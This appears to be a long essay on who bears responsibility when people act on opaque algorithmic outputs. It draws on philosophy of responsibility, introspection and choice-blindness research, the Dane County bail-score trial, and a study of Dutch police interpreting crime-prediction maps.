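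The dilemma is slightly oversimplified. If two judges work separately and agree, each has some reason to be more confident. If they disagree, Herbert can reread the file and may find something he missed. Uncertainty also doesn't normally cancel responsibility. A surgeon who must choose between two operations on evenly balanced evidence is still responsible for the choice. We can still defend the narrower claim that Herbert is not to blame for taking the wrong side in a disagreement he had no way to settle.

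### Following the better record

Herbert might settle the disagreement without any explanation by asking which of them has been right more often. Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes works but think it leaves many cases unresolved. Both may have equally good records, and often nobody can establish a record at all. For example, a company does not learn how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job, and a benefits office does not learn the truth about claimants it never investigates.

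The reply is stronger in medicine, where doctors more often find out who was right. In *Percentages and reasons*, Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) consider a doctor who is right in 85 per cent of cases and a program that is right in 95 per cent. Suppose the question is whether a patient has a tumour, so that exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If they never err on the same patient, they disagree in 20 per cent of cases, made up of the doctor's errors (15 per cent) and the program's (5 per cent), so the program is right in three quarters of their disagreements. If they sometimes err together, its share is higher. A doctor who knew nothing else would therefore do well to defer to the program whenever they disagree.

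Herrmann and colleagues distinguish first-order evidence, such as seeing the rain, from higher-order evidence, such as a friend's report that it has rained. The doctor has first-order evidence from the scan and the patient in front of her, while an opaque program gives her only the equivalent of a report. She can also judge how far to trust herself today, because she knows whether she is tired and whether this is a textbook case. She cannot judge the program in this way, because it makes mistakes that no person would make. One image classifier classified a dragonfly as a manhole cover with a probability of 99 per cent. In a hospital, a different camera or contrast medium might cause a program to make a mistake without the doctor seeing anything unusual in the picture. Herrmann and colleagues call the conflict between doctor and program rationally irresolvable, because she cannot tell whether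 today's patient is an easy case for the program or a very hard one.

That goes too far for a doctor with no special reason to trust her own judgment in this case. The overall rates are then her best evidence, and three in four is good odds. The rates become a poor guide once she has noticed something the program had no data on, such as a lump she felt. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this may justify setting the output aside altogether. The difficult cases are those where she has some reason for doubt but does not know whether the program already accounts for it.

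A system with a good average can also be wrong much more often about people like April. Suppose it assesses 1,000 applicants, 40 of them Black women, and is right about 950. It could be wrong about 20 of the 40 Black women (half) and only 30 of the other 960 applicants (about 3 per cent). Even if Herbert followed the better record every time, April would still have an even chance of an unfair assessment. Error rates for each group would reveal the problem, but someone has to collect them, and Herbert cannot do that from his desk.

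Relying on the system's track record also changes what Herbert can answer for. He can cite its results to explain to April why he trusted it, but he can't tell her what was wrong with her application.

### Reliability without understanding

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. Durán and Formanek had earlier worked out this view for computer simulations. The paper's example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence that the program is reliable can come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, from testing whether a result merely reflects a quirk of the model, from the program's past successes and failures, and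 from expert judgment.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem of opacity. If a second program explains the first, the doctor has to trust the second, which she may not understand any better.

They point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and that we still hold doctors responsible for that use, including any mistakes. The comparison is useful but limited, because a scanner gives the doctor a picture that she has learned to read and can compare with what she finds in the patient. If the patient moved, she can often see that the picture is blurred. A program that recommends a dose gives her a conclusion, and she may not be able to tell from looking at it whether it is good or bad.

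Durán and Jongsma concede that a reliable output entitles a doctor to believe it but not yet to act on it. Suppose a program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. They cannot determine from the output which course is better. Durán and Jongsma therefore want to keep a human in the loop to weigh the risks and the patient's wishes. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss the same gap between belief and action and still see reasons for fear.

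A reliable score may entitle the benefits caseworker to believe that the office has probably overpaid a claimant, but no amount of testing the software on other people's records will give her the lawful ground she needs to stop his payments.

### Engaging with the system's grounds

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that tests can show an opaque system to be accurate and fair. They still see value in letting doctors know the grounds for its recommendations, because doctors could then assess those grounds much as they would a colleague's. In their example, a transparent system recommends a different treatment from the one a doctor had planned. She finds that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, looks into it, and changes her mind after learning of a genetic disposition she had overlooked.

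If she had simply obeyed an opaque system, she would have given this patient the same treatment but learned nothing she could use for the next one. She would also have been badly placed to notice if the system had mistakenly linked ethnicity to a disease. Lim and colleagues also cite a case where researchers learned from a model. It associated creatinine, a substance doctors measure in the blood, with how patients fared after treatment for cardiac arrest, which led to a new score for deciding whom to treat.

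In both April's case and Herbert's, the system has taken a person's ethnic group into account. This is a reason for April's doctor to follow the advice, but a reason for Herbert to reject it. To tell the cases apart, the doctor and Herbert need knowledge of genetics and discrimination, which they have to supply themselves even after the system's advice has been explained.

Baum and colleagues want explanations that support this kind of judgment by stating which facts the system treated as reasons, how much weight each carried, and whether one fact cancelled another. In their example, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as evidence against April's integrity. An unscrupulous Herbert sees it as a sign of a rich, well-connected family that could be useful to the company. Once he knows how the system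 treated the bribe, he can knowingly agree or disagree with it, and April can hold him responsible for his decision.

Lim and colleagues make a weaker claim. They regard critical engagement as one reason to prefer transparent systems in medicine, and accept that greater accuracy might outweigh it. A hospital could reasonably choose an opaque system that saved noticeably more lives. But the hospital could not then claim that its doctors had assessed the grounds for each output, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible as if they had.

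Herrmann and colleagues take a similar view. They doubt that explanations are always enough, since a doctor may learn that the program relied on tissue far from the suspected tumour and still not know whether it has found an unknown connection or made a strange error. They find it increasingly attractive to limit the doctor's responsibility in some settings. In one of their examples, a program recommends a stitching pattern during heart surgery, and the surgeon has no time to discuss it at length. Responsibility could then lie with the manufacturer and the institutions of the health system.

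### Someone to blame and someone who can explain

In practice, responsibility often falls on the person nearest the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame so that the technology continues to look faultless, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

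At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument directly showed them how much cooling water the steam generator held. They had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe, but early headlines blamed human error.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Elish does not deny that the pilots made grave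 mistakes, but a typical news report dwelt on those mistakes and mentioned only later that Airbus knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors.

The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while the screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had found fault with the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, whereas the pilots and the plant operators knew that something was wrong. Partial knowledge may be the most dangerous kind for an operator to have, because it makes people think she should have acted, although it may be too little for her to act well. The caseworker is in this position because she had the file, and anyone who reads it afterwards, knowing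 that the decision was wrong, will probably find something she ought to have noticed.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Elish discusses the accident, as do Baum and colleagues. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking was switched off. The driver had been looking down, perhaps at a video. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Baum and colleagues call the driver the most salient candidate for responsibility, although not the only one, and they see it as an advantage of human involvement that such a candidate is easy to find. Elish's cases show the danger in this, since people who have found the driver may stop looking for anyone else responsible. The epistemic condition offers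 the driver some protection, because it requires us to ask what she could have known before we decide to blame her.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with swarms of autonomous machines in emergencies, distinguishes two problems. In a culpability gap, no human deserves blame for the harm. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain the decision to others. Naming Herbert as the person responsible gives April someone to be angry with, but both gaps remain open if he cannot tell her why the system ranked her so low, because he cannot explain the decision and it is unfair to blame him for the discrimination. An analyst who later examines the model may be able to explain exactly why April lost her place without being to blame for it.

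People's feelings of responsibility are a poor guide to whether they are responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. People with only one option felt less responsible when the drone crashed, and felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome. Two options were enough to prevent this, and four or six made no further measurable difference. The people with one option also made the best decisions.

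In the last round, however, Faas and colleagues made every action end in a crash. People with several options therefore reported feeling responsible just after an accident that none of them could have prevented. An office could produce the same feeling in a caseworker by adding a second button to her screen. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and do not think these make anyone morally responsible.

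### Sharing responsibility

If the caseworker cannot bear the responsibility alone, other people may have to bear some of it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of how this could work, which they call meaningful human control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, set out its two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
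- **Tracing:** at least one person who helped to design or operate the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

Some of the reasons a system should track are immediate, and others are the broader plans or aims behind an action. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to a reason for braking now but fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a benefits system may register every correction a claimant makes to his income figures, but if honest corrections raise his score, it is not responding to the office's more basic aim of paying people what they are entitled to.

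The tracing condition does not require the caseworker herself to understand the system, since a developer or a head of department might do so instead. The theory concentrates on control, and its supporters believe that a system can satisfy both conditions without explaining its outputs. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) were less optimistic that relying on someone else's understanding could secure responsibility for fully autonomous systems. They focused on knowledge and wanted an informed person at the point of decision.

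Baum, Kiener and colleagues consider software agents, which take so many small steps that nobody could sensibly approve each one. In their example, the head of a research group lets an agent handle her correspondence. She tells it in advance what matters to her and when to consult her, and later inspects what it did and revises her instructions. They argue that she then bears strict moral answerability, which means that she owes the people affected an answer even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

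Under this idea, the managers at Herbert's company who chose the hiring system would owe April an answer whether or not they knew about the bias. They might not deserve her anger, though, so she would not get everything that Baum, Mantel and colleagues wanted for her. Baum, Kiener and colleagues expect an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because the provider has a duty to supply a system that people can oversee and the organisation using it has a duty to appoint a competent overseer. They conclude that a system should not be used until people can oversee it.

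In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) spreads responsibility even more widely. She distinguishes liability for what one has done, a duty of care for a task, and an obligation to justify one's actions to the people they affect. A human in the loop can justify a decision only if they can follow the system's proposal, weigh the legal and moral aspects of the case, and do both without being rushed. If nobody understands how the system reached its result, Buddeberg thinks the human can at best explain why people chose to use the system or how they used it.

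Buddeberg draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young to argue that developers, companies, users and the wider public share a continuing duty to examine whether such systems are just. Young observed that a system of individual liability lets people excuse themselves by saying they did not know, were working for someone else, or had no power to change anything. The caseworker could make all three excuses, and they might all be true.

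But a responsibility that everyone shares does not help April much if she does not know whom to write to, and it could easily bring back the problem of many hands. To avoid this, an office has to divide the work among named people. The caseworker needs to know what the score leaves out and where it tends to fail, and she needs the time and authority to overrule it. The officials who chose the system need to know how often it is wrong, and about whom. If it is then wrong about a claimant in a way the caseworker could not have detected, those officials should apologize.

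## How can a real reason be told from a rationalisation?

A claimant who doubts the reason given in his letter could ask the caseworker whether she really stopped his payment because of his weekend job. She might sincerely say yes and still be wrong. For half a century, psychologists have been collecting evidence that people explain their choices fluently while leaving out what influenced them.

### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

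Much of this debate goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

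In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered some apparently unrelated questions. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for instance, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. Those explanations may well have been true, just as the claimant's weekend earnings are real, but the students almost always left out the word pairs.

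In the study closest to the caseworker's situation, sixty students guessed how the average student had behaved in three experiments, and some of them first saw a number showing how one randomly chosen person had behaved. The number strongly affected their guesses in some experiments and had no effect in others, yet they reported relying on it moderately every time. A caseworker who says that she gave the score "some weight" may likewise be giving the answer that sounds reasonable, whether the score decided the case or made no difference.

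Nisbett and Nancy Bellows also tested when people get their reasons right. Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, including her academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. The experimenters then correlated these reports with the actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.94 for intelligence, 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for how much participants liked her.

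A second group never saw the file and only guessed how such details would affect someone's judgment. Their guesses closely matched the participants' reports on all four qualities. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment usually apply a general theory about what influences such judgments, rather than remembering how they made it. Their explanation is right when the theory happens to fit. Both groups were right about intelligence because it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On this view, an explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. If a colleague could have predicted the caseworker's reasons from the benefit rules alone, her letter is weak evidence of why she decided this case as she did.

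Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses. They picked situations in which they expected people's reports to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Position may only have made the final difference in choices that depended mainly on something else, and some people may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. They do expect people to report an influence accurately when it is both noticeable and a plausible cause.

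A fraud score of 87 is easy to notice and is a very plausible cause of stopping a payment. The caseworker may therefore know that it swayed her but leave it out of her stated reasons because the law requires some other ground. A rationalisation can be a sincere mistake or a deliberate cover story, so a useful test has to work even when nobody else knows what she was thinking.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

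The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

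Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13 per cent. Including those who said later that they had noticed, the total was no more than 26 per cent. Participants noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time, but no more often when the faces were less similar.

Johansson and colleagues then had three raters compare the reasons people gave for faces they had chosen with those they gave for faces that had been swapped in, without telling the raters which were which. The raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. Some explanations for swapped faces were plainly invented, because they cited a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others must have come from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had picked the woman for her smile. Since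 the same people gave both true and false explanations in the same tone, an appeal officer cannot tell whether a letter gives the real reasons from how specific and assured it is.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, also reports that many people in earlier experiments missed the swap even when researchers allowed for attention, engagement and social pressure. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) answered two other critics and presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought everyone cited but nobody pursued.

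Still, choosing between strangers' faces has no consequences, and the participants had no notes to check, whereas the caseworker has a file, rules and perhaps an hour. The experiment shows that ordinary people can sincerely defend a decision they never made, but we can't use it to estimate how often officials do so.

### What the critics leave standing

Two psychologists replied to Nisbett and Wilson in the same journal a year later. They objected that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking. They thought it more useful to ask when people have such access than whether they have it.

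*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection to how people have used the stocking study. It argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. It says they also confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back on a decision. A shopper could report accurately that she compared the weave and found the right-hand pair finer, even if she didn't know why it looked finer.

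That is a fair defence of the shopper, but it doesn't help the claimant much. The caseworker may remember correctly that she thought about the weekend earnings and found them serious. But she can't remember how serious they would have seemed if the score had been 12, because that never happened, so finding out takes an experiment.

### Four ways a score can enter a decision

A caseworker who sees a high score and stops a payment may have had sufficient reasons apart from the score, may have found real evidence because of it, or may have deferred to it and said so. She is rationalising only if she fitted her reasons to the score afterwards.

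Decision-makers sometimes defer openly to an automated system. PBS Wisconsin reported a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man with three pending cases who had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted him to pay $300 for his release, while the defence wanted him released on a signed promise to return. Asmus, who was hearing the case, called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", a computer-generated risk score. Even if this is a bad way to decide about someone's freedom, everyone in the room learned what had tipped the decision, and the lawyers could have challenged it.

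Two tests help to separate the other possibilities. The dependence test is to change only the score in the file and see whether the decision changes. In the evidence test, a second person who has not seen the score reads the stated reasons and the evidence for them, and judges whether they justify the decision.

| What happened | Does the decision change with the score? | Does the blind reader accept the reasons? |
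|---|---|---|
| She had sufficient reasons anyway | No | Yes |
| The score led her to real evidence | Yes | Yes |
| She fitted reasons to the score | Yes | No |
| She openly deferred | Yes | Perhaps not, but the letter names the score |

Both tests are necessary. A decision that depends on the score may be sound, since a fraud score is meant to point staff towards evidence. If the blind reader rejects the reasons for a decision that would have been the same with any score, the caseworker has judged badly without being influenced by the score.

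The reader should be asked whether she would have stopped the payment herself on this evidence. If the rules allow either a warning or stopping the payment, a reader asked only whether stopping it was *permitted* will accept nearly every letter, including the rationalised ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an office prepares 100 matching pairs of files and tosses a coin to decide which file in each pair gets a low score and which gets a high one. Caseworkers refuse 30 of the 100 files with a low score and 70 of the 100 with a high score. None of the letters mentions the score, so no caseworker is openly deferring to it.

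If a high score never prevents a refusal, caseworkers would have refused 30 of those 70 files anyway. The other 40 refusals depended on the score:

70 − 30 = 40

Blind reviewers then read the reasons and evidence for all 70 refusals and uphold 40 of them. If these include all 30 that did not depend on the score, the remaining 10 rest on evidence that the score helped to find. That leaves 30 refusals that depended on the score and have no adequate reasons behind them:

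70 = 30 (sufficient reasons anyway) + 10 (evidence found through the score) + 30 (rationalised)

The office can identify the 30 rationalised refusals because the reviewers rejected them. Of the 40 refusals the reviewers upheld, 10 rest on evidence found through the score, but these look the same as the 30 that would have happened anyway, so the office cannot pick them out. A claimant whose refusal was upheld knows only that there is a one in four chance he would have kept his money if his score had been low.

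These figures depend on several assumptions, including that the pairs match, which is why the coin toss matters. If the office used the real scores instead, the high-score files would probably contain more evidence of fraud, and some of the gap of 40 would be due to that evidence.

A high score might also sometimes prevent a refusal, by making a caseworker check the file more carefully and find a document that clears the claimant. Suppose this would happen in 5 of the files that she would refuse at a low score. Then only 25 of the 70 refusals would have happened anyway, and 45 depended on the score. Without this assumption, the number that depended on the score is at least 40 and could be as high as 70.

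The assumption about the reviewers is weaker, since caseworkers also refuse people for poor reasons of their own. If the reviewers upheld only 20 of the 30 refusals that did not depend on the score, the other 20 they upheld must have depended on it, and the number of rationalised refusals falls to 20. The number of rationalised refusals always equals the number of independent refusals that the reviewers uphold, which could be anything from 0 to 30. The office can estimate this number by having the reviewers read the 30 low-score refusals as well. If they uphold 27 of those, the best estimate is 27 rationalised refusals and 13 that rest on evidence found through the score.

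Neither test catches one kind of rationalisation. The caseworker may make up her mind on seeing 87, then search the file for something to write down and happen to find a very good reason. The blind reader will accept it, so she counts as one of the 10 whom the score led to evidence. To detect this, the office would have to keep the score at 87 and change the evidence. If she still stops the payment when the earnings have been properly declared, and now cites a missing signature, the earnings probably didn't drive her original decision.

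The example compares a high score with a low one, but a low score can also influence caseworkers. If caseworkers who saw no score refused 45 files in 100, the low score would have prevented 15 refusals and the high score would have added 25. The right comparison depends on the question. A claimant with a high score may want to know how he would have fared with a low one, while an agency deciding whether to buy the software needs to know what happens without it.

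### The Dane County trial

An office can show the true score in some cases and hide it in others, though it can hardly give false scores to real claimants. Dane County did this in bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Its score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), rates an arrested person's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. It uses age and criminal history but not race or sex. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for either release on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or cash bail. The county's court commissioners, who run these hearings, are free to ignore the recommendation.

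In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they came in. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner a printout only when the number was even. In the 1,891 cases analysed from the first year, commissioners ordered signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout (about 75 per cent) and 705 of the 948 cases with it (about 74 per cent), so the printout had little overall effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise describes the average impact as negligible.

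It would be a mistake to conclude that the decisions did not depend on the score. A recommendation can push some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, and the average will hide both effects. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the figures that one needs to check this, using a slightly updated version of the same data:

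| Recommendation | Cash bail, printout hidden | Cash bail, printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Commissioners moved towards the recommendation in both rows. The arithmetic of the worked example applies to the first row. At the rate without the printout, commissioners would have set cash bail in about 145 of the 335 cases, but with it they did so in 173. If a recommendation of cash bail never led a commissioner to choose a signature bond, about 28 of the 173 cash-bail decisions, or one in six, depended on the printout. This estimate is rough because, with so few cases, the true gap between the two rates, observed here as 43 and 52 per cent, could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 percentage points.

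The full trial supports the same conclusion. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners set cash bail in 55 per cent of cases with the printout and 42 per cent without it. On the same assumption as before, nearly a quarter of the cash-bail decisions made with the printout in that group would have gone the other way without it. An interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), adds that bail types and amounts varied less when commissioners had the printout, as one would expect if they were all relying on the same formula.

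Imai and colleagues also found a hint that the printout affected women and men differently. Commissioners required cash bail in 21 per cent of women's cases without the printout and 16 per cent with it, while the figure for men rose slightly, from 26 to 28 per cent. The score ignores sex, so if the difference is real, it arose from how commissioners used the score. The data included only 400 women, so the difference may be due to chance, but no commissioner would have written it down, and only a comparison of many cases could have revealed it.

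The trial has some flaws as a dependence test. The printout listed the person's criminal history and age beside the score, so a commissioner may have reacted to a past conviction that she would otherwise have overlooked. According to Danser and colleagues, the prosecution and defence lawyers had access to the PSA in the same cases, and they may have argued differently because of it. The trial therefore measures the effect of the whole printout on the whole hearing.

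Commissioners who saw the score in half their cases might also have learned to weigh the facts as the formula does in the other half, which would make the measured effect too small. Imai and colleagues had to assume that one case did not affect another in this way, and they present some evidence for the assumption. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design could change judges' responses and therefore the measured effect.

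The PSA is also a simple formula with published weights, so it is not opaque in the way Rotterdam's 500 decision trees were. People can depend on a score they could have worked out by hand. This trial cannot show whether they would depend more or less on one that nobody can follow.

The dependence matters more because some people had to find money for bail as a result of a score that may have been a poor guide to their risk. Danser and colleagues found that people with high scores for missing court dates missed them only modestly more often than people with low scores, and they suspect that the PSA did not classify risk well in Dane County. Showing the PSA made no detectable difference to new crimes, missed court dates or days in jail.

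These analyses compare decisions and outcomes, not the reasons commissioners gave, so they cannot show how many of the decisions that depended on the printout were open deference like Asmus's, how many rested on evidence it brought to light, and how many were rationalised. To find out, someone would have to give the case papers and the stated reasons to readers who had not seen the score. A second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, may make this easier. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses its data, reports that the researchers could observe all the information the judges had when they decided. These readers could work from the same material.

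Dane County has ended the comparison. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The final results came out four years later. Once commissioners see the score in every case, there are no hearings without it to compare, so nobody can repeat the test unless the county withholds some scores again.

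## What happened when staff had to interpret opaque outputs?

The Dane County figures show how often a printout changed a decision, but not what the commissioners did with it. To find that out, researchers have to watch people work. One team did so for several years in a Dutch police station, and another for ten months in an American hospital. In both places, staff received outputs without reasons and had to turn them into something a responsible person could act on.

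### A map without reasons

The police study is *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king*, by Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva. It covers October 2016 to April 2019. Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing the intelligence department of a station in a large city and held 33 formal interviews with data scientists, managers, patrol officers and the department's staff.

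The Dutch police built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) themselves to forecast where and when burglary, car theft and similar crimes were most likely in the coming week. Their data scientists divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and gathered three years of records for each square. Of the 47 predictive variables in each record, 19 described the people and houses, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households, and 28 described crime, such as the number of days since the last burglary. The computer learned from these records to estimate the probability of a new crime, and it coloured the riskiest squares on a map. The police left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

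Local police managers were supposed to use the map to plan patrols, but they did not want to work with it. One told a member of the intelligence staff, "You lost me at http." *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier report on the same research, quotes the system's lead developer. He thought police officers were "very eager to act and not very eager to think", and recommended explaining the predictions by "echoing what the police officers themselves say". Explanations produced this way are likely to appeal to officers, whether or not they are true.

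After a 2015 trial of CAS in five cities, evaluators from the police academy gave the job of explaining its predictions to "intelligence officers", who until then had looked things up in police databases. That work had low status and required no special knowledge of technology or policing. The officers were now to update each prediction (for example, if the police had just caught a burglar), add details such as the usual method of breaking in, and explain why the crime was likely. The data scientists agreed, but one said the officers "just get the maps", and they saw no need for the officers to understand the model.

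Asking the officers to explain a prediction confused the question of why the software had coloured a square with the question of why burglars might go there. An officer with access to police files can investigate the second question, but unless she knows the answer to the first, she cannot tell whether she has found the reason for the prediction or only a fact about the neighbourhood. Dennis himself confused the two. He suggested that an officer who sees a burglary prediction might remember that the area has a drug problem, reason that addicts rarely prepare their crimes well, and conclude that the houses have poor locks. Each step is plausible, but none of this reasoning comes from the model.

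### Messenger, interpreter, curator

At first the intelligence officers passed the predictions on unchanged, a role that Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva call the messenger. CAS divided each day into six blocks of four hours and covered four types of crime, so an officer had to choose a block from a menu 168 times (6 × 7 × 4) to cover the whole week. She typed each prediction into a document with its crime, day, hours and neighbourhood. The finished list had about 28 periods and 56 places. The officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true, and one assumed that "all police managers probably know what's behind the predictions". The managers did not know, and they found the lists too long and too vague to use.

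Managers and data scientists both pressed for more, so the officers tried to learn why squares turned red. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would display the reasons for each prediction. "Even if it's only a top three, that's already something," said an officer called Wendy in the study. The data scientists answered that the algorithm did not easily display this, and sent a list of the 47 variables. The list did not show which variables mattered for a given square on a given day.

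The officers had a practical reason for asking. One of them, Fred, explained that if a square was red because of many past crimes there, the police could drive around the area to prevent the next one. If it was red because the residents had money, the police should warn them and get them to improve their locks. Without knowing why the square was red, he could not tell which advice to give.

The officers were left to interpret the outputs themselves, so they went through old crime reports. CAS often predicted burglaries for the morning. Residents who come home to a burglary can usually report only a period, such as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the officers shrewdly guessed that CAS counted the crime at the start of that period. If they were right, the morning peak partly reflected when people leave for work. The officers suggested another way of calculating times, but the data scientists replied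 that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in an area where cars were not allowed, Dennis insisted that it was a parking area.

The officers had more success with the police. They met patrol officers and managers, showed them predictions, and learned that the police wanted short reports with local detail and, if possible, suspects. In this second role, as interpreters, the officers cut the list from about 28 periods to five and from about 56 places to two. They removed predictions that made no sense to them, such as a burglary forecast when there had been no burglaries the week before. They added details that might explain the remaining predictions: a rehabilitation centre nearby, student houses, outdated locks, or people who had committed crimes in the area before. An officer called Ben summed up the message to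 managers as "It is like this for these reasons."

These explanations resemble rationalisations, except that the officers were explaining a forecast rather than their own decision. The facts they cited may all have been correct, but nobody knew whether the forecast had anything to do with them. Naming suspects also undid a safeguard, because the police had kept individuals out of the model to prevent profiling. The officers now added them by hand, and an algorithm's forecast appeared to support their choices. Deleting the predictions that seemed senseless did less obvious harm. The most useful forecasts are those the police would not have guessed, and the officers were most likely to remove these.

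Managers liked the new reports and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Meanwhile, the officers were losing faith in CAS. Their head of department told them that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". The officers asked the local IT desk for an Excel tool to help them label, store and count police reports. It made no predictions, but they could see how it calculated every figure. In this final role, which the researchers call the curator, the officers identified problems through their own analysis and sometimes checked afterwards whether the output from CAS matched their findings.

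The switch changed the advice considerably. In one comparison that the researchers reproduce, CAS forecast car theft between midnight and 4 a.m. on every day except Monday, while the officers' tool forecast it for Monday morning, Tuesday afternoon and four separate periods on Wednesday. For public nuisance, CAS forecast the early hours of Saturday and Sunday and the tool forecast late evening on Thursday and Friday, so the two shared no hours. The comparison does not show which was more accurate.

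The managers did not notice how much of the advice was the intelligence officers' own judgement. "We should keep these choices away from police management," the head of intelligence said, because managers only needed a clear recommendation. The officers reduced their presentation to a single slide with brief advice and no source. Managers checked their phones during the talk and then generally did what the slide advised. One of them, Harry, trusted a recommendation because he assumed that people who knew about CAS had thought about it. Waardenburg and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that police officers were growing more convinced that algorithmic decisions were superior and objective, although the advice they received came largely from the intelligence officers' judgement.

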